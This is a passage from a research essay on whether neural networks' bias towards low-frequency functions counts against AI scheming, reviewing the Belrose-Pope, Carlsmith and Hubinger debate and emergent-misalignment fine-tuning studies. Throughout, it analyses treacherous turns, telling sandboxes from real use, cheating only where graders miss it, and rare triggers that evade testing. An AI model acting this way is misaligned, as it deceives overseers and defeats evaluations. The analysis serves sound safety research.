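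A rough calculation shows why the theorem doesn't apply to strings of 100 bits. For a transformer 4,096 units wide with 32 layers, the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B, the exponent is about 59. The theorem would then require $100^{59} = 10^{118}$ insensitive strings, but only about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits exist. The number of possible strings first reaches the required number at a length of about 535 bits, and the theorem may apply only to much longer strings than that.

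Engineers add a small constant to the spread in layer normalisation to prevent division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that with any such constant, a transformer whose answers must keep a fixed margin of confidence fails on every non-constant function once the strings are long enough. That includes majority, which their trained networks also learned perfectly at 100 bits. Such a result can't show that a function is out of reach for a practical model unless it also gives the length at which the failure begins.

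### Whether one bias suits every task

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier search for better activation functions to transformers. They also tuned part of the attention calculation and tested each design on tasks other than the one they had tuned it for.

On toy algorithmic tasks, the gains were often large. For example, models learned to add four-digit numbers two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. But a design tuned for one task rarely helped with another and often did worse than the standard design. The exceptions were mostly closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in the usual order and in reverse. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over much better from one dataset to another. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit natural language better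 than code and are poorly suited to algorithmic tasks.

This is a reason to be cautious about most of the evidence on sensitivity, because it comes from tasks much more like the algorithmic ones than like language. A bias that determines what a transformer learns about strings of bits may matter less, or help more, when it learns from text. We also can't tell from learning speed whether the tuned designs favour more sensitive functions or less sensitive ones.

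### Simple statistics first

Researchers have also studied which statistics of the data a network learns first. The tendency to learn simpler statistics first is called distributional simplicity bias. Unigram statistics describe how common each word is, and a language model can use them to predict the next word without looking at the context. Bigram statistics describe which words tend to follow the previous word, and trigram statistics describe which words tend to follow the previous two.

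Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence in *Position*. Refinetti and colleagues (2023) found that networks first learn the differences between class averages, then how features vary together, and later more intricate statistics. Belrose and colleagues (2024) extended this finding to real data. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) found that language models' predictions match unigram statistics very early in training, then bigram statistics, then trigram statistics. As evidence about the mechanism, Chang and Bergen (2025) showed that language models develop a bigram subnetwork early in training.

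The progression from unigrams to trigrams concerns the statistics of the training data, whereas spectral bias concerns the function a network learns. Still, a bias toward functions with low sensitivity would predict the same order. A unigram predictor ignores the context, so changing a word in the context never alters its prediction. A bigram predictor responds to changes at one position, and a trigram predictor responds to changes at two. We therefore can't tell from this progression whether a model favours simple statistics or insensitive functions.

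Biderman and colleagues offer a simpler possible explanation, that networks first learn the patterns that occur most often in their training data. Networks would then learn low-frequency functions first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes those functions so common. This also predicts the observed order, since a single word occurs at least as often as any pair containing it, and a pair at least as often as any triple containing it. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* similarly argues that networks learn a dataset's main patterns first.

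Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with rising amplitudes is evidence that networks fitting one-dimensional curves don't always learn the strongest pattern first. The order in which language models learn unigrams, bigrams and trigrams doesn't separate the effect of a pattern's length from the effect of how often it occurs. A better test would compare a common pattern that spans many words with a rare one that involves only two. For example, closing a quotation depends on a mark that may be far back in the text, but quotations are common in stories. If models learned such patterns before rare word pairs, how often a pattern occurs would seem to matter more than how many words it spans.

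Biderman and colleagues raise similar doubts about OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Early in training, its predictions are approximately the best flattened versions of its final ones, as if it learned one spatial dimension after another. This looks like a simplicity bias, but they say it is unclear which kind, or whether existing theory could have predicted it.

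### Measurements on pretrained models

Haris and colleagues came closest to a direct test on pretrained language models, using GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma. On passages of 256 tokens, they measured how strongly the output responded to small changes in each token's embedding. In the three models for which they report the count, between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together these tokens had at least half. The first and last tokens had the most influence, but every token had some.

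Haris and colleagues contrast this count with a theoretical ceiling of 1,024 influential tokens, derived from average sensitivity, and conclude that the models are simpler than average sensitivity suggests. The comparison is weak because the shares add up to one, so no more than ten tokens could each reach a tenth. The first and last tokens may also stand out more because of how attention treats those positions than because the function is simple. A more informative calculation estimates an upper limit on how much of each model's function lies in terms of degree 15 or more. For all four models, the limit based on noise stability was lower than the one based on average sensitivity, by a factor of between 2 and about 10.

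These figures describe models after training, so they do not show whether training itself prefers insensitive functions. A trained model may have low sensitivity because the text it learned from requires little, and Bhattamishra and colleagues note that practical language tasks typically have much lower sensitivity than parity. Showing a preference would require rules that differ in sensitivity but fit the training text equally well. The studies that isolate such a preference used small networks and strings of bits. The largest of the four pretrained models, Gemma, has only about two billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

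The label-noise experiments on images suggest a test for a large model. One could add artificial rules to its training text, each occurring equally often but depending on a different number of tokens, and check saved copies of the model to see when it learned each rule. The rules would also have to be about equally hard to find by search, since the failure on five bits among 100 shows that a rule can be hard for a transformer to learn for reasons other than its sensitivity.

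## Judging the argument that scheming is a high-frequency behaviour

In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used spectral bias to argue that AI systems are unlikely to scheme. The argument takes up only two sentences of their essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, but it is the best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about deception from the frequency of a function.

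### The argument and its place in the essay

Writers on scheming call the moment when a schemer stops behaving well the treacherous turn. A competent schemer would wait until it could succeed, so it would have to tell real use from a sandbox, a closed environment in which developers test a system. With one unstated step added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Neural networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change.
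2. A schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it is outside a sandbox and could escape.
3. A function whose output changes a lot when its input changes a little is a high-frequency function. (This is the unstated step.)
4. So the bias of neural networks counts against scheming.

The essay is mainly a reply to the counting argument for scheming, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in *Scheming AIs*. In the version he prefers, a wide variety of goals would lead a system to scheme, while the goals that earn high reward without scheming are much more specific, so unless we have strong reason to think that training favours those specific goals, we should take the possibility of a schemer seriously. Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, networks should always overfit, which they don't.

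Belrose and Pope make the point about frequency near the end of their essay, in a short list of reasons to think that inductive biases work against scheming. Another reason they list is that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. They introduced the list with "very briefly" and promised a fuller treatment in a future post. Belrose later commented that they planned to write up the point about low frequencies "in the next month or two". A search turned up no such post, though they may have published one. They base their estimate that scheming will emerge spontaneously with a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less" on the whole essay, not just this argument.

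A good argument of this kind would still matter a great deal, as an example from Carlsmith's reply shows. Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is a good guess if we know nothing else, but the count hardly matters once we learn that Bob loves Mexican food and dislikes Chinese. Spectral bias is supposed to be similar evidence about what training favours. Carlsmith agreed that such evidence could quickly outweigh the count, and thought examining it directly would be more productive than debating the philosophy of counting.

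### What kind of bias the argument assumes

Belrose's comments give a more exact version of the premise about networks. Belrose wrote that low-frequency functions are more common among those a very wide network computes when its parameters are random, before any training. This holds under weak assumptions about the activation function and the spread of the random parameters. Because this version doesn't depend on the order of learning, it avoids an easy objection to the two sentences in the essay, which is that a network that learns high frequencies late still learns them in the end.

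The assumptions may not be so weak, given how complex the random tanh networks of Teney and colleagues became with large weights. Teney and colleagues also cite earlier work that found spectral bias with ReLUs but not with S-shaped activation functions. In that work, the bias also varied with depth and the size of the weights.

The premise also describes a network before it has learned any features. Pope himself had discussed this limitation in 2022 in *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*, his commentary on inductive bias papers. He took the experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues to imply that networks can acquire inductive biases from their training labels, and thought that many of the biases of people and AI systems probably come from complex interactions between architecture, training process and data. He was also surprised that Hong and colleagues could remove the frequency bias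 from a network and have it still work well on some tasks. It is reasonable to guess that a new network prefers low frequencies, but that guess is much less informative about a language model after long training.

### Does a schemer change what it does?

Carlsmith replied to the essay a day after it appeared. He supposed that training prefers models that behave similarly on the training data and afterwards, and asked, "In what sense is a schemer violating this standard?" A schemer pursues the same goal in both settings. Carlsmith was asking what we can infer about scheming from the absence of overfitting. He left the specific claims about inductive biases for the promised post, but his question applies equally to the argument about frequency.

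One possible answer is that frequency describes the relation between a network's inputs and its outputs, and the outputs change at the treacherous turn regardless of what stays the same inside the network. Belrose and Pope could easily accept this answer, because they regard goals as a way to categorise patterns of behaviour, not as separate things inside a system.

However, the answer applies to much more than scheming. Moving one pawn by one square can change the best move in a chess position from an attack to a retreat. Adding "don't" to a request to delete a file reverses what a useful assistant has to do. If networks could not learn behaviours that change sharply in response to small cues, they could not learn to follow instructions. Belrose and Pope themselves describe an AI system as a collection of "contextually-activated heuristics", each of which must also switch on and off with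 the context. The argument therefore needs another difference between a treacherous turn and ordinary competence. The most promising one is that training rewards ordinary competence but not the turn.

Another version of the argument does not mention subtle cues. AISafety.info, an introductory AI safety site, described it in *What are Inductive Biases?* (2024) as the claim that a treacherous turn is high-frequency because behaviour shifts between the training distribution and the test distribution. But a shift in behaviour is high-frequency only if the inputs on either side of it are close together. A low-frequency function can give completely different outputs for inputs that are far apart, since even the slowest wave takes opposite values half a cycle apart.

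Whether a realistic test of an AI agent is close to a real task depends on how distance is measured. The two might differ only in a single file name, and most measures over text would then put them close together. But a network that has learned to tell tests from real tasks may represent them very differently internally. Hacohen and Weinshall found a similar difference between distance in pixels and distance in a network's last hidden layer.

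One commenter below the article argued that frequency is a low-level concept, and that it isn't obvious how to build high-level concepts out of low-frequency parts or how to judge whether the result is itself low-frequency. The commenter therefore found Belrose's argument too vague to be very persuasive, but added that claims about the "low description length" of maximising utility are about as vague.

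Pope had made nearly the same point before the essay. He wrote in his roundup that the NTK of a new network provides a list of functions and a measure of how easily the network can learn each one. We can readily rank these functions by frequency, but not by how much learning them would incline the network "towards liking geese". He thought this was why research on inductive bias had focused on frequency instead of values or deception. Pope called the difficulty of expressing deception in NTK terms the "real bottleneck" for using the NTK in alignment research, and suggested experiments on pretrained models as a way forward. The essay's frequency argument avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the treacherous turn is high-frequency.

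### Whether the rigour carries over

The disagreement about formal reasoning was sharpest in an exchange between Belrose and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who takes scheming more seriously. On 1 March 2024, Hubinger wrote that the essay contained a basic mathematical mistake. In his view, Belrose and Pope had counted functions, while a proper counting argument counts infinitely long strings of bits, each of which a computer reads as a program.

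His own calculation divides a system into a world model, a search procedure and a goal, and assumes that aligned and deceptive systems differ only in the goal. Let $a$ be the number of bits needed to specify the simplest aligned goal, and $l$ the number needed to specify merely that the goal is a long-term one. On his account any long-term goal is enough for deception, so the bits after the first $l$ can take any value. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1,

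$$\frac{\text{probability of a deceptive goal}}{\text{probability of an aligned goal}} = \frac{2^{-l}}{2^{-a}} = 2^{\,a-l}$$

With $l = 10$ and $a = 15$, for example, a deceptive goal is 32 times as likely, and swapping the two values reverses the odds. Hubinger acknowledged that one could dispute that $l$ is smaller than $a$, and that the division into three parts is unrealistic.

Belrose replied that networks are nothing like programs drawn at random, and that an obviously incorrect formalism is worse than none. When Hubinger said he distrusted simplicity arguments that lacked mathematical backing, Belrose answered that the literature on spectral bias is "quite rigorous" and grounded in facts about how network architectures work.

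That is a fair description of much of the literature. Bietti and Mairal's theorem, for instance, gives the exact rate at which the eigenvalues fall for spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. But nobody in the exchange mathematically stated the claim that a treacherous turn is high-frequency, so the rigour supports the premise about networks but not the one about scheming.

Hubinger's calculation has the same gap. He compared using a formalism to running an argument through a proof-checker, which catches invalid steps but doesn't check whether the assumptions are true. The ratio follows from his values for $l$ and $a$, but no one has measured these quantities for a real network, or shown that training favours goals in proportion to $2^{-l}$.

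### Simplicity arguments in favour of scheming

People who argue that training favours schemers often appeal to simplicity too. They say that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training can give it a very simple one, whereas a system that values good behaviour for its own sake needs a goal that matches what its developers asked for. They conclude that if training favours simple systems, it should favour schemers.

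This argument faces the same objection as the frequency argument, because its proponents must say which kind of simplicity they mean and show that training prefers it. Carlsmith distinguishes several kinds. One is the length of a program that does what the network does, written in an ordinary programming language, and this length depends on the language. Another is the number of parameters the network uses to do the same thing. He warns against using "simpler" to mean "more probable beforehand", because that makes the claim that simple systems are more probable true by definition.

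He also estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, so a schemer without the concept of honesty would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer needs that concept anyway to understand what its developers want, so a simpler goal saves only some of the extra parameters needed to make an existing concept the goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about $10^{15}$, then 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

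Carlsmith calls these figures rough and says the details would be tricky to work out. He also points out that a schemer may need extra machinery for deciding when to cooperate and when to defect. In his reply to the essay, he judged that this added complexity outweighs any reduction from having a simpler goal. If so, simplicity would count slightly against scheming.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks prefer short programs at all. In *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that functions with fewer burdensome details correspond to exponentially more parameter settings, so a random choice of parameters would favour them much as a random choice of programs favours short ones. Belrose, by contrast, "would be shocked" if the bias of neural networks towards simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The answer could matter because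 parity, for example, has a short program but the highest possible frequency, and a treacherous turn might also be simple by one measure and complex by the other.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes a related gap in interpretability research, which studies what networks compute internally. Networks learn something like algorithms, often as ensembles of partial programs and rules of thumb, but the link between this internal structure and generalisation "remains to be mathematically clarified". Without a mathematical account of that link, neither frequency nor description length reliably predicts whether training will produce a schemer.

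### Writing the switch as a function

We can get further by writing the treacherous turn down as a function, which neither the essay nor the replies to it did. Let the cue $c$ be $+1$ when the system is in a sandbox and $-1$ when it is not. Let $x$ stand for everything else in the input, $g(x)$ for the system's behaviour in a sandbox, and $h(x)$ for its behaviour outside. The whole function is

$$f(x,c) = \frac{g(x)+h(x)}{2} + c\,\frac{g(x)-h(x)}{2}$$

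Setting $c = 1$ gives $g$, and setting $c = -1$ gives $h$. For functions of bits, degree corresponds to frequency. If neither $g$ nor $h$ has a term above degree $k$, then $f$ has no term above degree $k+1$, because only multiplying by the switch $c$ can raise the degree.

If a system always cooperates in a sandbox ($g = 1$) and always defects outside it ($h = -1$), then $f = c$. The system copies one bit of its input, which is about as low-frequency as a non-constant function can be. A more dramatic change in behaviour, with a larger difference between $g$ and $h$, increases the coefficients in the second term but leaves their degree the same.

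In the kernel regime, an extra degree does increase the number of examples needed. With 100 input bits, there are 100 products of degree 1 and 4,950 products of degree 2. In a fully connected network, all products of the same degree have the same eigenvalue and therefore the same learnability. Because the learnabilities add up to the number of examples, learning one product of degree 1 almost completely takes close to 100 examples or more, and learning one of degree 2 takes close to 4,950 or more. The difference could matter on a small dataset, but it is a weak obstacle for a model that learns from a large part of the internet.

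All this assumes that $c$ is already available as a single quantity. If the network must compute $c$ from many raw inputs, the degree can rise by much more than one. Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments suggest that a cue equal to the parity of 40 bits would be very hard for a transformer to use. The difficulty then lies in recognising the situation, and acting on it adds little more.

A language model may learn to recognise the situation for reasons unrelated to scheming. Exam questions, software tests and messages between colleagues contain different kinds of text, so a model that can tell them apart will predict the next word better. Carlsmith's discussion also assumes a model with detailed knowledge of the world and of its own training. Such a model has some version of $c$ available, which makes the frequency argument much weaker. A model without that knowledge probably can't scheme,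 whatever its spectral bias.

A cue could still be too subtle if the network represents it only faintly. If $c$ changes the network's internal values a tenth as much as other features do, then with fixed features, gradient descent takes a hundred times as long to make use of it. This delay depends on how strongly the network represents the cue, rather than on how easily a person would notice it. A person may miss a single word in a long document that still has a large effect on the network's internal values.

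### A trigger that almost never occurs

The frequency argument is weaker still if the opportunity to defect is rare. Suppose a well-behaved system computes $g$, and a schemer computes a function $f$ that differs from $g$ only on a share $p$ of all strings of $n$ bits. Their average sensitivities then satisfy

$$\mathrm{as}(f) \le \mathrm{as}(g) + 2pn$$

This holds because each exceptional string has $n$ neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and each pair of neighbours counts twice in the average, once for each string. With 1,000 bits and a trigger present in one string in a million, the schemer's average sensitivity exceeds the well-behaved system's by at most 0.002. The low average sensitivity of AND is a special case.

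The full spectra of $f$ and $g$ are also nearly identical. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the average squared difference between the two functions is $4p$, or 0.000004 in this example. Even if that difference consisted entirely of the highest-degree terms, it would barely show up in a measurement of the function's frequencies. A bias against functions with high average sensitivity therefore gives almost no reason to expect the well-behaved system rather than the schemer.

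The calculation shows that a bias of this kind can't rule out rare exceptions, but it gives no reason to expect the schemer. A function can differ from $g$ on one string in a million in a vast number of ways, and nearly all of them would not help achieve any goal.

Other measures of smoothness might register a rare trigger. The kernel norm can be large because of high-frequency components that are too small to affect an average, and a measure of the steepest change anywhere in the function would also register an isolated switch. Using the frequency argument against rare triggers would require showing that training large language models penalises something like the steepest change, and most of the evidence on transformers concerns averages. The averages in the calculation are also over all strings of bits, most of which would not correspond to meaningful text.

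### The strongest version of the argument

Belrose and Pope's point is much stronger if it starts from what the training data require. Suppose the system never has an opportunity to defect in training, so $c = 1$ in every example, and the right behaviour is always to cooperate, which we write as an output of 1. The data then don't determine what the system should do when $c = -1$. Of all the functions that fit the data, a learner biased towards smooth functions should choose one that extends the trained behaviour without adding a change the data don't require.

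A model with two weights shows how this works. Let its output be $a + s\,b\,c$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights and $s$ is the strength with which the model represents the cue. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest $a^2 + b^2$. The fit requires $a + sb = 1$, so the weights are $a = 1/(1+s^2)$ and $b = s/(1+s^2)$. When the cue takes its new value, the output is

$$a - s\,b = \frac{1-s^2}{1+s^2}$$

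| Strength of the cue, $s$ | Output when $c = -1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.60 |

A bias towards low frequencies means that the constant, which has degree 0, has the larger eigenvalue, so $s$ is below 1 and the output stays positive. The system may cooperate less firmly outside the sandbox than inside, but it doesn't switch to the opposite behaviour. Besides a change of sign, a treacherous turn would need a workable plan, which neither the data nor the bias specifies.

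This version also explains why chess moves and requests not to delete a file are not counterexamples. The training data contain many cases where a small change in the input calls for a very different output, so the network has to learn to respond to such changes. If the data contain no cases that reward a treacherous turn, the smoothness argument gives a reason not to expect one.

But the conclusion depends on what the network extends. Suppose a controller for a building's heating and cooling is trained only in winter. The right output is one unit of heat for each degree below the target of 20, so 5 units at 15 degrees and 2 units at 18. The simplest continuation of this straight line gives −5 units at 25 degrees, which means cooling. The controller's output has reversed, without any training on cooling, because it extended its behaviour as smoothly as possible. A controller that had learned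 only to always heat would also match the direction of every winter output, but it would keep heating in summer.

Carlsmith's question applies here in a sharper form. If a network has learned to cooperate because it predicts that cooperation will serve some goal, the smooth extension of that rule includes defecting when cooperation no longer serves the goal. If it has learned simply to cooperate, the smooth extension is to keep cooperating. Both networks fit the training data and give the same outputs on it, so no measurement of frequency on the training inputs can distinguish them. A bias towards low frequencies does not settle which rule training tends to produce unless we know which variables the bias applies to.

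The argument also fails if training rewards a switch. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay, agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting arguments are weak. But he thought that the way developers train AI systems, including the data they use, could reward systems that scheme over honest ones. Belrose replied that there was no need to address this possibility without a concrete proposal for how it might happen.

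Suppose that people or programs score a system's work and catch some kinds of cheating but not others. A system that cheats only where it won't be caught then earns more reward than one that never cheats, so training rewards the system for distinguishing situations where cheating is caught from those where it isn't. Spectral bias might delay learning this distinction, but there is little reason to expect that it would prevent the system from learning it if the reward is consistent and the cue is well represented. Training would then teach the system to behave differently when watched and when unwatched. This would still fall short of scheming, since the system might have no goal beyond its reward.

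How much this matters depends on the kind of training. Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of scheming applies to goal-directed models trained on long, varied tasks, not to models that only predict text. The smoothness argument is most convincing where the training data only show good behaviour to imitate. It is less convincing where training rewards whatever achieves an outcome, because a system can earn reward by noticing small differences between situations.

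### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is relevant to only part of this dispute. Suppose a model behaves better on tasks that contain signs of being a test than on otherwise identical tasks. This would show that the model represents something like $c$ and that its output depends on it. The claim that such a switch is too high-frequency to learn would then be false for that model.

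The pairing matters because tests and real tasks usually differ in other ways too. If a model misbehaves on 5% of the tasks it describes as tests and on 15% of the rest, the first group may just give it less reason to misbehave. Evaluators can attribute the difference to the cue only if they change the cue and keep the task the same.

Even a clean result would not show that the model was scheming, because the good behaviour in tests would also have to serve a goal that the model pursues later. Human writing contains many descriptions of people who behave more carefully when someone is watching, and a model trained on it may reproduce the pattern without any plan. Safety training could also produce the effect if its examples look like tests, because the model would then have been trained to behave well mostly on inputs of that kind. A smoothness bias predicts that the trained behaviour will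 fade as inputs become less like the training examples, which also happens in the model with two weights when $s$ is below 1.

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to behave differently on a particular cue, and found that this behaviour can survive later safety training. This shows that a network can learn and keep such conditional behaviour, but not that it would learn it without deliberate training.

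Finding no difference would be equally limited evidence. If a model defects in only one situation in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 1% chance of including at least one such situation. Tests designed around likely opportunities to defect would be more likely to reveal defection, provided the model could not tell them from real opportunities.

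## Measuring biases towards high-level behaviours directly

Nobody has worked out the frequency of a behaviour such as deception, but researchers can still test whether training favours it. They could train models that differ only in their spectral bias and compare how they behave. They could use a pretrained model's gradients to estimate how readily it would learn the behaviour. Or they could fine-tune a model (train it further) on a small dataset that fits two behaviours and see which one it learns.

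### Training models that differ only in the bias

Quintin Pope asked for the first kind of test in 2022. He had read that hat-shaped activation functions can remove spectral bias. He wanted someone to try them in a language model at least the size of BERT, an early Google model, and look for systematic differences in how it generalises. He also wondered whether enough data would "wash out" the difference.

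The experimenter would train several models with each of two activation functions, using the same text in the same order, and check with label noise or a similar test that the two groups differ in spectral bias. The experimenter would then run the same behavioural tests on both groups, ideally comparing models at equal loss, since otherwise the results could differ just because one group learns faster.

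The main difficulty is the number of training runs needed. If the rate of some behaviour varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the means of two groups of five runs has a standard error of about $0.63\sigma$. An experiment with ten pretraining runs could therefore miss any effect smaller than about $1.3\sigma$. Each model must also be capable enough to show the behaviour.

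Nobody seems to have run this test on language models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters with six optimisers and compared their losses on held-out web text. In the smallest model, the losses under Muon and under Adam, the usual default, differed by nearly the same amount, 0.07, on every batch of text, so neither optimiser made the model relatively better at some kinds of text than at others. Replacing the GELU activation function with two alternatives had no such effect either, but changing the training data did. A model trained on academic papers or computer code never came to match one trained on web text, even with the same optimiser.

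This is some evidence that data do remove the effects of differences in design, but only for average loss, which a behaviour confined to rare situations would barely affect. Zhang and colleagues did not test a hat function or measure spectral bias. The agreement between models also weakened on text unlike the training data and disappeared on random tokens. Unfamiliar inputs are where we would most want to know whether two models behave alike. Dragutinović and colleagues found such a difference in a two-layer transformer, which extrapolated to related but unseen data when trained with stochastic gradient descent but not when trained with Muon.

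Even a clear difference in behaviour would be hard to attribute to spectral bias, because a new activation function also changes the scale of the values inside the network and the best learning rate. A stronger experiment would alter the bias in several unrelated ways and check whether the behaviour changes with the measured bias each time.

### Reading a behaviour off a pretrained model's kernel

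The NTK of an untrained network shows little about deception or values, but Pope guessed that pretraining on text would change the kernel, making semantically meaningful behaviours easier to learn and therefore easier to find in the kernel. He expected biases towards such behaviours to be very difficult to estimate and knew of no attempt to do so.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) gives a small example of such a change. In a network learning addition modulo 29, one block of the kernel's leading patterns at first overlapped little with waves in the sum $a+b$. After training, the block contained these waves almost completely, scoring 26.5 out of 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions. The network uses these waves to compute its answers, so we can learn something about its method from the trained kernel.

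Doing this for a language model takes a lot of memory. Lin estimates that the gradients for 1,000 examples, 100 million parameters and 100 possible outputs would fill 40,000 gigabytes. *Spectral Reach* (2026) computed a kernel's patterns in full, but only for a model of 3.8 million parameters, one text sample and 40 vocabulary items. Lin instead used the Lanczos method, which approximates the top $k$ patterns from $2k$ multiplications without storing the kernel. In Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained model from Google, the leading patterns matched grammatical features such as parts of speech better than a standard analysis of the model's internal values did. These features are categories that people recognise, though they are very different from high-level behaviours such as deception.

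A question about one behaviour doesn't require the whole kernel. Let $M$ measure the behaviour, for instance by how much more probable the model makes a harmful answer than a harmless one, and let $L$ be the loss on some fine-tuning data. A small step of gradient descent of size $\eta$ changes $M$ by about

$$\Delta M \approx -\eta\,\nabla M\cdot\nabla L$$

This takes only two gradients. It is exact only for a vanishingly small step, but fine-tuning often moves a model so little that the kernel stays useful. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often follows the kernel's predictions when the task is phrased as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about regularised fine-tuning.

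*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applied a version of this calculation to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated settings. Nadaf calculated how the first Adam step on insecure code would change the preference of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, for misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and did the same for identical code presented as teaching material. The insecure version raised the preference more than the teaching version in 69% of 75 groups of questions, though the average difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both. The first step also predicted which questions would shift most over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

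The forecast was much worse at distinguishing harmful data from harmless data. By the same measure, a step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than a step on insecure code did. After training, a judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned in the insecure code runs, but 4.5% to 8.0% in the runs on the teaching version. The forecast mostly shows which answers any training can easily change, and it comes from a single model.

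*Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared the gradients of fine-tuned models' harmful answers with the gradients of individual training examples. Given one insecure and one secure piece of code, the comparison would rank the insecure one higher about 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model, where chance is 50%. This may help developers trace a problem to its source, but only after the model has misbehaved.

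### Letting fine-tuning choose

A preference test takes less compute than pretraining matched models, and it measures the behaviour directly. The experimenter chooses training data that fits two behaviours, fine-tunes a model on it, and tests the model on inputs where the behaviours differ. Teney and colleagues did this with images that each joined a digit to a photograph.

Emergent misalignment can serve as such a test for language models. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to Nadaf, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved well would also have fitted the training data.

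Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why fine-tuning arrives at the general behaviour. They used 6,000 examples of bad medical advice to try to train a model to give bad advice only on medical questions. They first mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when one-sixth of the data was bad advice, and with a smaller share it learned neither the narrow nor the general behaviour well. They succeeded by adding a penalty for changes to the model's predicted probabilities on questions outside medicine, measured by KL divergence from the original model.

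| Fine-tuning data and method | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

They then compared the general and narrow solutions in three set-ups. In one, they trained a single list of numbers that is added to the model's internal values at layer 24 of 48. In the other two, they trained adapters of different sizes, which are compact tables of weights added to the frozen model.

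To compare efficiency, they rescaled each solution's trained parameters to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical data. The narrow solution usually needed larger parameters to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's. To compare stability, they replaced the trained parameters $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$ and $\varepsilon$ sets its strength. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three set-ups. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, narrow models became generally misaligned.

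The two-weight model of the treacherous turn, with output $a + s\,b\,c$ and a cue of strength $s$, gives a similar result for the size of the weights. Here an output of 1 means bad advice, and $c$ is $1$ for medical questions and $-1$ for others. Giving bad advice everywhere requires $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the sum of the squared weights is 1. Giving it only on medical questions requires $a = \tfrac12$ and $b = 1/(2s)$, which makes the sum 25.25 when $s = 0.1$. The narrow behaviour has the smaller sum only if $s$ is above about 0.58. A preference for unconditional behaviour would make a well-behaved model less likely to turn treacherous, but in this example it spreads bad advice from medical questions to all others.

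One commenter on the post was surprised that the general solution fitted the medical data better, since it seemed to need only to be simpler. A contributor to the work suggested in reply that a narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question, and that cross-entropy heavily penalises such failures. For example, if the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. A narrow model that gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the rest has a higher average probability, 0.57, but also a higher loss, 0.83. The commenter doubted that models misjudge what is medical so often, and the contributor had not yet tested the idea.

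Another commenter proposed that a change of personality is an "order 0" change, while a conditional policy requires the model to find an "order 1" correlation between input and output. This is close to the difference between degree 0 and degree 1 functions of bits. But the commenter added that some personalities are conditional, so the distinction isn't clear-cut.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a measure of preference. First, the general solution had a lower training loss, so the two behaviours did not fit the data equally well. Part of that gap may come from the KL penalty, which kept the narrow model's behaviour unchanged outside medical questions but made it somewhat less accurate on them. Second, the method may have missed a better narrow solution.

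The result also depends on how one tests for misalignment. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until Soligo and colleagues scaled up the trained parameters. These models had learned the general behaviour, but too weakly for it to show without scaling.

### How widely the preference holds

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 met this standard on both seeds.

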